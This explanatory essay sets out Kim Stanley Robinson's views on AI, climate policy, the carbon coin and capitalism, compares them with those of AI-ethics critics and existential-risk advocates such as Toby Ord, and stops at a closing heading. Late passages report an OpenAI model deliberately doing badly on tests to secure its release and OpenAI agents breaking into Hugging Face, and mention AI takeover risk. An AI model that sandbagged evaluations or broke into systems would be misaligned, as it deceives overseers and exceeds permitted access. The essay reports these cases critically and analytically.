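# Kim Stanley Robinson on climate, capitalism and AI risk

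## Robinson's work and his statements about AI

Kim Stanley Robinson is an American science fiction writer who has written more than twenty books. He holds that climate change, inequality and the rules of the world economy are the urgent problems of this century, and he has said so publicly for most of the 2020s. AI is a side subject that he discusses when interviewers raise it, and his answers do not form a systematic view. He has called runaway machine intelligence a mere metaphor, and he has praised a language model for drafting laws. He has talked far more about Mars, money and ice, and those remarks are easy to misread as opinions on AI.

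In the debate around Robinson, political economy means the way laws, institutions and power determine who owns, produces and receives what. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. Robinson's views can be compared with those of two camps. Existential-risk advocates hold that reducing existential risks, above all from AI, should be a top global priority. AI-ethics critics are researchers and writers who stress the present harms of AI and the power of the companies that build it.

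### The novels

Robinson took his doctorate in English at the University of California in 1982, with a dissertation on the novelist Philip K. Dick. In Knych's interview *Kim Stanley Robinson*, he explained that his teacher, the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, trained him to look at history through political economy first. He drew on that training in the Mars trilogy (*Red Mars*, *Green Mars* and *Blue Mars*), which he wrote between 1989 and 1995. The books follow settlers through two centuries of making Mars habitable, while corporations on Earth outgrow most governments. Competent AIs help the settlers. Robinson said in *Future Visions with Kim Stanley Robinson*, an early 2023 episode of the podcast Seldon Crisis, that he names nearly all his talking computers Pauline, after a figure in Robert Browning's poetry.

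*Aurora* (2015) is the novel in which Robinson thought hardest about AI. A starship carries colonists to another star, and its engineer, Devi, asks the ship's quantum computer to write a narrative of the voyage. The computer has recordings of every room over some two hundred years but no method for deciding what matters in them, so it reads novels to learn what people find significant. Robinson told McKinnon that the book had been turning into a depressing sort of prison novel until he dreamed that the ship asked to be the narrator. He threw out his drafts and rewrote everything but the first and last chapters in the ship's voice. The ship calls itself "we" for nearly all of its narration and switches to "I" just before it burns up near the sun.

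This ship should not be read as a forecast, because novelists have reasons to write conscious machines whether or not they expect any. In *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) points out that a conscious robot raises the stakes of a story, and that a machine that acts conscious without being so is very hard to portray.

*The Ministry for the Future* (2020) made Robinson a public voice on climate. It opens with a heat wave that kills 20 million people in northern India, then follows an international agency that represents future generations. Barack Obama and Bill Gates both recommended it. *Kim Stanley Robinson won't read aloud his climate disaster scene* (Prengaman, 2026) reports that he has done more than 600 speaking events since the book came out. He told the newsletter writer Sam Matey (2026) that it is peculiar for a novelist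 to become a public intellectual overnight. Most of his comments on AI since 2020 come from these public appearances. They are spoken answers to other people's questions and are best read as conversation.

### No Singularity

In 2013 Adam Ford interviewed Robinson about the Singularity, a hypothetical moment when self-improving machines exceed human understanding and control. According to 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* (2013), Robinson called it "a metaphor only" because too many "ifs" would have to be met before a machine could evolve itself to such power. A forecast that needs many conditions is indeed less likely than any one of them, but how much less depends on how likely each condition is and whether meeting one makes the next more likely.

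Robinson also thought that self-improving machines would probably ignore people and move on. He likened this to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which humanity's children merge into a higher mind and leave their parents behind. The novel's plot is little evidence of how such machines would treat people.

Two years later, Robinson was blunter in an interview about *Aurora* with Dave Haeselin for the magazine Public Books. e-flux Conversations' *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history* reproduces his answers on AI. Robinson said computers might come to talk well enough to pass for human, but they would still be tools, without human consciousness and poorly placed to act in the world. He then acknowledged that the ship in *Aurora* acts capably in the world and even intervenes to stop a civil war. He attributed this to the ship's quantum computer and conceded that progress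 in quantum computing is hard to predict. He still ruled out the Singularity and said, "We will remain the responsible parties when it comes to history."

Readers can take that sentence as a forecast that people will keep control of events, or as a moral claim that people must answer for what happens, including what their machines do. The moral claim would hold even if the forecast failed, since somebody built the machines and switched them on. Robinson did not separate the two, and wanted both to keep attention on human decisions. He had little patience for the idea of uploading minds into computers, which he considered bad science fiction and a new outlet for a religious yearning for immortality.

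### A mirror of human stories

In early 2023, McKinnon asked Robinson on Seldon Crisis whether human culture had already primed AI to be dystopian, and Robinson said it absolutely had. A New York Times journalist had just described a long exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for him and talked about nuclear codes.

According to Robinson, a chatbot draws on a vast stock of human sentences. When someone asks what it wants, its answer comes from what people have written about AI, which means essays, warning editorials and a lot of science fiction in which the machines take over. So it replies that it wants to take over the world. "That's what it's been trained to want," he said, adding at once that it does not actually want it. He traced the chatbot's declaration of love to robot stories of the 1940s by Asimov and Lester del Rey. None of it shocked him, because he saw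 the chatbot as a mirror, without judgment, that reflected what people think in a rather degraded form.

Robinson guessed that dystopias outnumber utopias in that stock by 1,000 to one. He also suggested 100 to one and said he didn't know. He based the guess on his experience as a writer of utopian fiction who seldom sees any. The mirror account requires only that grim stories about AI outnumber hopeful ones by a good margin.

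Robinson was wrong, though, to describe the chatbot as searching a file for similar-sounding material and compiling the results, because a language model has no such file. During training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Companies then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. When someone types a question, the model uses its weights to compute how likely each possible next piece is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights store some passages almost word for word, but they keep only statistical patterns from most of the training text. Bing's chatbot could also run web searches, but it still composed its replies this way.

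The mirror comparison still holds after this correction, because the weights come from human writing, but an experiment Robinson proposed holds up less well. He suggested telling ChatGPT to answer only from *Interzone*, a British science fiction magazine, and to leave out the American ones, since British writers such as Iain Banks have imagined machine minds with more sympathy. That instruction might change the tone of the answers, but it could not remove the American stories from the weights. A proper test would need two models, one trained on British text and one on American.

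Robinson has had a low opinion of the Turing test since before there were capable chatbots. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Robinson considers this a very low bar because people are easy to fool. They half believe that their talking computers think, even when they know better. He expected the next chatbots to pass for a while and then, presumably, to reveal that they were machines.

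Robinson nevertheless told McKinnon that an AI might well produce a novel one day, given enough processing power, some ability to teach itself, and good human advice on what to try for. He believed in this "way more than I believe in humans going to the stars". The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because he wrote *Aurora* to show why starflight fails. But he was talking about his own trade, and he called the obstacles difficult rather than impossible.

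### Drafting laws with AI

The most hopeful use of AI that Robinson has described is in government. In a conversation recorded in 2024 for the first annual conference of a European policy organization, he suggested that citizens could use generative AI tools to work out policy proposals together, building on the online consultations that Taiwan and other countries already run. He called this "rapid-response governance". The Centre for Future Generations, which summarizes the conversation in *The future, accelerated*, presents the idea as a possible upgrade to democracy, but Robinson also warned that malignant actors could "pervert it from the top". For example, whoever picks the citizens, chooses the model or writes its instructions can tilt a proposal before any legislator reads it. Robinson described the 2020s more generally as a race in which good and bad developments are both speeding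 up.

The following March, Robinson gave an example on stage with Stephen Heintz, the president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund (Robinson and Heintz, 2025, *A Logic For The Future*). When an audience member asked whether representative government could scale to eight billion people, Robinson described a Taiwanese scheme he had only just heard about. By his account, the organizers call in a group of citizens, rather like a jury, with meals and perhaps paid time off. The citizens spend a day brainstorming about a political problem, and a language model then turns their sticky notes into two draft bills, which the legislature has agreed in advance to consider. Robinson said that "for once" AI assistance looked useful. He liked the speed (he reckoned the model took thirty seconds to do a job that might take a person two months) and the fact that the draft gets around gatekeepers and lobbyists.

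This is secondhand, so it is better evidence of what Robinson finds promising than of how well the scheme works. He also argued that a human drafter would be biased, but by his own account a chatbot gives back the assumptions in its training text, so it would carry them into a bill as well. His view had plainly changed since 2023, when he told McKinnon that what a chatbot does is "not quite summarization". He now praised it for summarizing, the task that had given his fictional ship so much trouble. His approval had limits, since earlier in 2025 he had told Matey (2025) that he worried about clean energy going to the pursuit of AGI while people still lack clean water.

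### Surprise, and a bubble

Robinson's fullest statement on AI dates from August 30, 2026, when the radio host Ronnie Lipschutz asked him whether the technology was now driving history. He was "as confused as anyone", he said in Sustainability Now!'s *Speculations on Conjunctural Futures* (2026). Language models do things that surprise him, and he believes that they surprise their makers too. He also thinks the makers are too impressed. The models are not sentient, what people call hallucinations are simply mistakes, and at bottom a model works out which word is most likely to come next. (That is a good deal closer to the truth than the file search of 2023.)

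Lipschutz wondered whether he wrote any differently from an AI, since he too put down whichever word sounded right after the last one. Robinson partly agreed. He said nobody writes "a spry toddler" because "spry" is used for old men, and writers learn such things from the prose they have read. But he thinks good style adds accuracy, music and a spark of the writer's own mind, and he finds that AI prose falls short of this. To him, it reads like the lowest common denominator because it is. This is a judgment of taste about current AI prose, and it does not contradict what he said in 2023 about the novels an AI might write later.

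His claim that the models are hitting their limits is harder to defend. Since the 2023 podcast they have gone from chatting to working as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, November 2026). AI also writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so at least one of the "ifs" of 2013 now looks less remote.

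His statements about AI finances were better supported. He told Lipschutz that AI is partly a financial bubble and that the companies may never earn back what they spend. He doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI would ever sell shares to the public, but Anthropic filed to do so on October 26. Ten days later AI shares fell steeply, and Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending. The drop does not prove there was a bubble, but the investors' worries matched the doubts Robinson had described in August. He expected language models to keep working after a crash but worried about who would bear the losses. He mentioned pension funds that had invested, government bailouts and a possible depression.

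## Why he puts climate and the economy first

Robinson has made his case for putting climate first in pieces, to different interviewers, over about five years. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Planetary boundaries are physical limits. They are thresholds for things like carbon dioxide in the air and the loss of species, which Johan Rockström, Will Steffen and colleagues proposed in the journal Nature in 2009. On Seldon Crisis in February 2023, Robinson called them "hard limits".
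2. Crossing them could cause a mass extinction and wreck civilization. In the same conversation he guessed that people would survive in tiny numbers, because they are so resourceful.
3. The means of avoiding this exist. He listed forests, farm soils, kelp beds and machines that pull carbon dioxide out of the air, and said (again in February 2023) that the methods were all worked out.
4. Profit-seeking and the interests of fossil-fuel producers hold those means back. In October 2020 he told O'Keefe (2020), who interviewed him for the socialist magazine Jacobin, that saving the biosphere makes no profit under capitalism and so "we will never do it".
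5. Rapid emissions cuts therefore come before everything else. In early 2025 he told Matey (2025) that they are "a sine qua non for everything else succeeding".

Robinson describes the boundaries as cliffs, which is stricter than the 2009 paper. Rockström's group placed each boundary at the cautious end of a range of uncertainty, and for carbon dioxide they chose 350 parts per million when the air already held about 387. In *Paying Ourselves To Decarbonize*, a February 2023 essay in Noema, Robinson suggests defining safety as a return to 350. By that standard the world crossed the line in the late 1980s, and civilization has not crashed. He needs only the weaker claim that the danger grows with the size and length of the overshoot, which strong evidence supports. He also speaks of a runaway greenhouse effect. Most climate scientists doubt that human emissions could set off a true runaway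 like the one that probably dried out Venus, but they worry about warming that causes further warming, for example when thawing tundra releases more carbon dioxide and methane.

The carbon budget in the essay is stronger evidence for his view. Emitting about 400 gigatons (billion tons) more carbon dioxide would create an even chance of warming passing 1.5°C. Burning all the extractable fossil fuels would release about 3,000 gigatons, so roughly 2,600 gigatons' worth has to stay in the ground. At the 40 gigatons a year that Robinson cited in 2025, the remaining 400 would last ten years.

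He was less cautious about the means in 2023 than he has been since. Two years later he told Matey that no single way of removing carbon dioxide is adequate, and that it was unclear whether any of them could scale up and who would pay. He ranked cutting emissions first, followed by removing carbon, cooling the planet for a while, and holding the polar ice in place. Aircraft could do the cooling by spreading sulfur dioxide high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as the volcano Pinatubo did in 1991. Robinson said Pinatubo cooled the planet by a degree or two for about five years, but the cooling was closer to half a degree and lasted about two years. To hold the ice, engineers would pump water out from under the fastest Antarctic glaciers so that they nearly stop moving. He conceded to Matey (2026) that this may not be physically possible. The world therefore has the tools to cut emissions,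 but several of the tools for repairing the damage are still proposals.

Part of his premise about profit no longer holds. By early 2026 he was telling Matey that clean energy had become cheaper than dirty energy. "The game has been won. It's just not over yet," he said. A company can now make good money building solar farms, which the 2020 version of his argument did not allow for. The premise still holds for removing carbon dioxide, which hardly anyone pays for, and for the owners of oil and gas, who lose money if they leave it in the ground. In 2025, drawing on a book by Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, he had also warned that the world was adding clean energy on top of fossil fuels instead of replacing them. By 2026 he thought the petrostates, the countries that live off selling fossil fuels, were going into "fire-sale mode". Cheap solar panels will not stop those countries from selling, and may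 make them sell faster.

Robinson told Matey, however, that rooftop panels running fans and air conditioners might spare India the mass deaths he had imagined in *The Ministry for the Future*. He added that a catastrophe in which tens of thousands die would still be a failure.

Robinson's conclusion is stronger than his earlier steps support. A sine qua non is something nothing else works without, but there can be several at once. Preventing nuclear war is another, because a nuclear war would also ruin every other project. Robinson himself said on Seldon Crisis that people look away from nuclear weapons as if they had solved that problem. Emissions cuts can therefore be necessary without deserving the next dollar or hour ahead of everything else. The argument also doesn't show how dangerous AI is, so he can't rank climate above AI without relying on his separate doubts about the Singularity.

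### Counting the future

The extract in Science Friday's *'The Ministry for the Future' Imagines A Dark But Hopeful Future* includes the founding text of the novel's agency, which calls the rights of future generations "as valid as our own". Economists often give future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, reducing their value by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. To find the present value of a later loss, they divide it by one plus the rate, once for every year of delay.

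At a discount rate of 3%, economists value $1 trillion of climate damage in 100 years at about $52 billion today, because they divide it by 1.03 a hundred times, or by about 19.2 altogether. At 7%, they divide by about 868 and get about $1.2 billion. A government that used 7% would refuse to spend $2 billion today to prevent the trillion-dollar loss, while one that used 3% would be willing to spend $40 billion.

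There are two decent reasons to discount. Money invested today normally grows, and people a century from now will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. But both reasons assume the economy will keep growing, and severe warming could stop it. Robinson's own objection is moral. In a 2025 discussion with Matey about trawling the seabed, he said that profit from wrecking the Earth "is a form of theft from the future".

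### The carbon coin

Robinson's best-known remedy is a currency called the carbon coin. He explained in Resources' *Facing Fears and Imagining Innovation for Climate Change with Kim Stanley Robinson* that, in the novel, central banks pay one coin for every hundred tons of carbon that anyone, from an individual to a country, removes from the atmosphere or keeps in the ground. The geohydrologist Delton Chen proposed a similar currency in the real world.

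In the Noema essay, Robinson explained how the financing works. Whoever earns a coin can sell it for dollars on the currency exchanges, and the central banks guarantee a minimum price higher than the cost of storing the carbon. If storage costs $100 a ton, for example, the minimum price of a coin for a hundred tons has to be more than $10,000, and anyone who can store the carbon for less makes money. At present, people who want to remove carbon usually have to pay to do it.

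The banks would create the money, as central banks already do in quantitative easing, when they buy bonds with new money. By Robinson's count, the central banks of the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan put at least $10 trillion into their economies after the pandemic began. He wants about $5 trillion a year, or about 6% of world output in 2020, to go first to decarbonization and from there to everyone else, largely as wages. Carbon taxes would bring some of it back. Five years after the novel came out, he would change little in it, according to *Author Kim Stanley Robinson on climate fiction navigating the climate crisis* (Butler, 2025). He regretted mentioning blockchain, because he had only meant digital money.

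The obvious worry about the carbon coin is inflation. In *Money's Place*, Seijo (2023) reads the novel's economics as Modern Monetary Theory, which holds that a state with its own currency cannot run out of money and that inflation is the real limit on its spending. Robinson prefers to cite John Maynard Keynes, who wanted governments to create jobs with new money when economies crash. Under either theory, a carbon coin is riskier than ordinary quantitative easing. A central bank that has bought a bond can later sell it to take the money out of circulation, but it can't sell buried carbon. Taxes would have to remove the money instead, and Robinson is vaguer about the taxes than about the spending.

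Somebody also has to decide what earns a coin, and Robinson admits that the definition "gets a little loose". A forest can burn down after its owner has collected the money. A payment for leaving oil in the ground achieves nothing if nobody was going to drill there. Venezuela's heavy oil may be such a case. Matey pointed out to Robinson in 2026 that developing it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, in a market that already had too much oil.

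### Paying petrostates to stop

Robinson defines a petrostate as a country that gets at least half of its national income from selling fossil fuels. In February 2023 he estimated that the fuel these countries would have to leave in the ground was worth about $500 trillion, nearly six times world GDP in 2020. Nobody has that much money, he said on Seldon Crisis, and creating it from nothing would probably "cause the idea of money to explode".

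He still wants to pay the owners of oil reserves something, for practical reasons. Nation-states control about three quarters of the world's oil reserves, and many use the revenue to run schools, police forces and airports. Lenders have also accepted the reserves as collateral, so he fears that writing the reserves off overnight would bring down the world economy.

He envisions a treaty in which a petrostate promises to leave its fossil fuels in the ground in exchange for much less than they are worth on paper. The country would receive the money in installments over about a century, because it would have needed that long to sell the oil. The government would also give up some sovereignty and let inspectors check that it spends the money on green projects and that its leaders don't pocket it.

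Paying the petrostates $500 trillion over a hundred years comes to $5 trillion a year. Those payments are worth about $158 trillion today if discounted at 3%, and about $71 trillion at 7%. But $5 trillion a year is also the entire sum Robinson wants the central banks to create for everything, including new power systems, transport and farming. Full compensation would leave nothing for the rest, so the petrostates would have to accept far less.

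The $500 trillion figure is rough. The essay's list of possible petrostates includes China, India and the United States, none of which is close to his threshold of half. With those three, the list covers more than four billion people, but on the podcast he put the number at about two billion.

Critics of the essay told him that the world might as well pay serial killers not to kill. Robinson had expected this objection and granted that paying would feel like extortion. He replied that practically everyone has used fossil fuels, and that every government has to keep its citizens fed and employed. He calls this attitude "eco-realpolitik". It is a reasonable answer about blame, but a country that expects compensation has a strong incentive to exaggerate its reserves or look for more. Negotiators would need to set a cutoff date after which new discoveries don't count.

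### A cap on pay and wealth

Robinson would also limit inequality directly. He told Matey in 2026 that everyone should first have enough for a decent life, and that nobody needs more than ten times that. If an adequate income were $50,000 a year, the ceiling would be $500,000. He says American corporate executives now make a thousand times as much as entry-level workers. Topanga New Times describes a similar rule in the novel, where a fixed ratio ties the highest pay to the lowest, so executives at the limit can earn more only if the lowest-paid employees do too.

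Robinson says that above the ceiling "you get progressive taxation". He may mean a true cap, which requires a 100% tax, or just steep rates. Wealth is harder to cap this way than pay. Many households own nothing or are in debt, so a limit of ten times the lowest wealth would allow no one to own anything. The ratio works only with a guaranteed minimum, which is why he discusses adequacy before the cap.

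This remedy has the loosest connection to climate, because a country could cap wealth and keep burning coal. But Robinson told O'Keefe that capitalism naturally produces both a degraded biosphere and extreme inequality, and he wants to fix the two together. He expects the larger change to come in stages, from today's market-led capitalism back to Keynesian policy, then to social democracy and democratic socialism, and finally to a system that has no name yet. He finds many of the solutions in socialism but doesn't call himself a socialist.

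### The cooperation problem

Robinson knows that his remedies need governments to cooperate far more than they do now. In his March 2025 talk with Heintz, he said that the system of nation-states is "not fit for purpose" for governing a planet, and Heintz agreed on that point. He also complained about the COPs, the yearly United Nations conferences where countries review the 2015 Paris Agreement. Every country has to approve each closing statement, a requirement he called "impossible". He expected the organizers of that year's meeting in Brazil, COP30, to propose a looser rule.

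Even so, he defends the agreement and thinks its critics expect the wrong thing from it. On Seldon Crisis he granted that requiring unanimity makes it slow and weak, but argued that whatever does pass carries more weight because everyone has signed. He compared it to a marriage, a promise with no sheriff to enforce it. As an example of progress, he cited the fund for climate damage in poor countries that governments had just created at COP27 in Egypt, though he admitted it had no money yet. After attending COP30, he told Matey that the meetings are "a cracked mirror" in which countries see their own failure, and that there is no point in blaming the mirror. In his view, the work that counts happens back home, in legislatures, central banks and energy industries. He has never treated success as certain, and in 2020 he said the agreement could still turn into another League of Nations, the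 body that failed to prevent the Second World War.

This is a fair defense of the meetings, but it supports his remedies less well, because they depend on promises that someone can enforce. A carbon coin needs central banks that will honor a minimum price for decades, and a petrostate will want to know who will make the payment in year 60.

Robinson's essay offers the start of a better answer. A carbon coin doesn't need every country, because a handful of central banks issue most of the money the world trades in, and he noted that the rest of the world would benefit if the banks of the large economies moved first. He was encouraged by the Network for Greening the Financial System, in which more than a hundred central banks and other authorities study such ideas. The US Federal Reserve left that network in January 2025. He wants the coin to be exchangeable for dollars, so the Fed's absence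 is a serious gap.

### What he calls a distraction

A distraction claim is a claim that concern or excitement about one problem takes attention or resources from a more urgent one. Robinson has made such claims about Mars and birth rates.

Robinson discussed Mars on Seldon Crisis because Robert Zubrin, the president of the Mars Society, had accused him of dangerous pessimism about limits to growth. Robinson said he would love to see a scientific station on Mars, like the ones in Antarctica, and he still likes the idea of making the planet habitable over thousands of years, once people have solved their problems on Earth. He objected to Elon Musk's talk of Mars as an escape hatch, because the soil is toxic and cosmic rays may damage the brain. During a climate emergency, he considers the idea "a dangerous distraction". His worry makes sense, since people who believe they can move to Mars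 have less reason to look after Earth, but he did not show that many people think this way.

In early 2025 Matey asked him about the alarm over falling birth rates, which Musk has also promoted. Robinson called it "another way to distract us from the huge dangers of climate change". He argued that women with education and legal rights choose to have fewer children, and that a smaller population would be easier on the biosphere. That is a good argument against the alarm, but he offered little support beyond his distrust of Musk for the claim that it distracts people.

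Robinson has come closest to a distraction claim about AI later in the same interview, when Matey asked about using solar power to desalinate seawater. He said that if the clean energy "all gets burned on chasing AGI" while people go without water and toilets, then some people are choosing to ignore the world's poorest. His objection to the pursuit of AGI was about who gets the energy, and someone who fears AGI and wants companies to stop building it could fully agree with him.

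Robinson does not say in any known interview that fear of AI draws attention away from climate. In a 2023 conversation, he discussed both chatbots and Mars but called only Mars a distraction. Readers who credit him with the claim about AI are extending his remarks about Mars and birth rates.

He has also rejected the claim that research into reflecting sunlight is a distraction. Some environmentalists oppose the research because the hope of a quick fix might weaken the will to cut emissions. Robinson told Matey in 2026 that this was a real hazard in the 1990s but that such work has since become "a practical necessity".

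## How AI-ethics critics and existential-risk advocates compare

Many AI-ethics critics have called fear of AI a distraction, a claim Robinson has not made. A well-known dispute began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter's writers cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that described language models as systems that assemble likely-sounding text without understanding it. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the letter.

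### The critics' distraction claim

They replied within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to address transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But they complained, in a passage that appears in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, that fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed those proposals.

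The four authors also objected to longtermism, the philosophy behind the letter, which holds that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They called it a "dangerous ideology", according to *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

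The critics' argument depends on who gains from the warnings. A company that warns that its product could end the world is also telling investors how powerful the product is. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that doubles as advertising "criti-hype". A catastrophe some years away costs the company nothing today, whereas rules on pay, copyright or pollution would cost it money at once. People who picture AI as a creature with its own plans are also less likely to ask who built it and who profits.

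Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 researchers, executives and others in signing a one-sentence statement on extinction. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI treated as a global priority alongside dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war". They did not mention climate change. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". According to Baker, the harms it hid included AI's consumption of resources, which is "fueling climate collapse".

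The claim resurfaced in September 2026, when Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all urged a slowdown in AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that the executives' sincerity doesn't matter, since talk of extinction is convenient for them either way.

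The technology journalist Paris Marx, who wrote *Hyperscale*, a book on data centers, connects the claim most directly to Robinson's subject. In Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), Marx says that technology companies posed as climate leaders around 2020 and have since abandoned their targets to pursue generative AI. Some build gas plants on site when they can't connect to the electrical grid. Marx calls the idea that AI models might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion", and a very effective way to distract people from real harms.

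Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and activist, is more interested in the money. In an interview with Farah, *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he argued that AI's dominance is not inevitable and that people can fight it. He has often warned that an AI salesman can persuade your boss to replace you with a system that can't do your job. That warning is now less accurate for programmers, because AI agents do a good deal of skilled programming, but his view of AI as a bubble is close to Robinson's.

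The critics are right that these companies have an interest in how people talk about AI. But a warning can be true even if people profit from it, and this one also hurts the companies. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings. Some of the people giving the warning are also hard to dismiss as salesmen. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. He said at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told an audience in Toronto that November that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

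Christiano also talked about the incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticized the pause letter. The incident makes it harder to dismiss misbehaving AI as an imaginary future harm. The critics can fairly answer that OpenAI built and ran the agents and is responsible for what they did. The four authors made the same argument about AI harms in 2023.

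Lennard's version of the claim holds up best against these objections because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But it is about where public attention goes, so only evidence about that can settle it.

### Chiang, Robinson and capitalism

The science fiction writer closest to Robinson on capitalism is Ted Chiang. In 2021 he said that most fears about technology are really fears about "how capitalism will use technology" (Notre Dame, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). He had made the point more sharply in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, which responded to Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that corporations already pursue one goal and ignore the consequences.

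Chiang also doubts that AI can set off an intelligence explosion by designing ever better versions of itself. In a 2021 New Yorker essay, he compared the idea to a compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. An improved compiler can process its own code and run faster as a result, but doing it again gains nothing. The comparison shows that self-improvement can stall, but unlike a compiler, AI research keeps producing new methods, and AI already does part of that research.

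Chiang told TIME that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is "a really interesting story idea" and that it is jarring to hear people discuss it as a real prospect. Robinson said much the same when he called the Singularity a metaphor. But they differ on what science fiction should do. Chiang doesn't want it to put anything above being good art, while Robinson put a monetary policy into a novel and then spent years recommending it to audiences.

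Robinson shares the AI-ethics critics' interest in who owns the machines and who is made worse off by them. His complaint about clean energy going to AGI while people lack water would fit easily into the DAIR statement. But he starts from the biosphere rather than from the people AI harms. If a company ran its data centers entirely on new solar power that nobody else needed, most of Robinson's complaint about energy would disappear, but the critics would still object to how the company got its training data, what it paid its workers and how much power it held.

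Robinson is also much more hopeful than the critics about large technical projects. He wants governments to study spraying sulfur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and pumping water from under glaciers, and he liked the idea of a language model drafting bills. The critics' way of thinking raises good questions about all three, including who would control them and who could refuse them.

### How existential-risk advocates rank problems

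Existential-risk advocates also worry about power, but mostly about people losing it. Humans decide what happens to orangutans because humans are more intelligent and better at working together, and AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass us at both. Nobody knows how to ensure that such systems' goals would match ours. The philosopher Toby Ord, in the podcast episode *Toby Ord - Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), illustrates the difficulty with a parable about a program trained to spot tanks in photographs. It did well in tests only because the tanks had all been photographed under cloudy skies, and it had learned to recognize clouds. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal might take control permanently, and then people couldn't learn from the mistake.

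To compare this danger with others, the advocates multiply how likely a disaster is by how bad it would be. Then they ask how neglected the problem is and whether more work would help. For example, Gowers (2026) calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the world's population.

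By the same arithmetic, preventing the heat wave that opens *The Ministry for the Future*, which kills 20 million people, is worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point. The method therefore favors AI only if the risk is large enough and people can reduce it. The 0.1% is the weak point, since nobody can measure how much a mathematician's work changes the odds of extinction. Climate scientists can at least estimate how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes.

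Ord made the best-known comparison in his 2020 book, *The Precipice*. He estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he restated the figures and said which way he thought each risk had moved.

| Danger | Ord's 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
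| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |

In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained how he reached his figure for AI. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future, which together give 10%. Both numbers are judgments, and he warned readers of the book to treat his estimates as rough orders of magnitude. But his ranking of AI above climate change can hold even if the estimates are far off. If the 20% were only 2%, the risk from AI would be 1 in 100, still ten times his figure for climate change.

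Ord lowered his estimate of the climate risk for two reasons. The world is no longer heading for the worst of the standard emissions scenarios, partly because people have acted. Scientists have also narrowed their estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, used to give a likely range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. Its likely range is now 2.5°C to 4°C. Extreme outcomes, which account for most of the existential risk, have become much less likely, but moderately bad ones have not.

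In 2024, Ord was encouraged that language models had been trained on so much writing about human values and did not pursue goals the way game-playing systems did. By late 2025 he was less comfortable. Companies were again training models through trial and reward, and he described tests in which an OpenAI model deliberately did badly because it had been told that a high score would prevent its release. He said AI posed the greatest risk "at the moment", especially this decade. Christiano goes further and thinks AI may try to take over within three years.

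Accounting for neglect moves AI further up the ranking. If every doubling of a field's budget buys the same amount of progress, the next dollar does 100 times as much good in a field with $100 million as in an equally important one with $10 billion. That assumption is reasonable for research, where people tend to find the easy results first, but it works badly for solar power. For decades, each panel that countries bought helped make the next one cheaper, so solar was a good place to spend money even though the field was crowded.

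### Can climate change be an existential risk?

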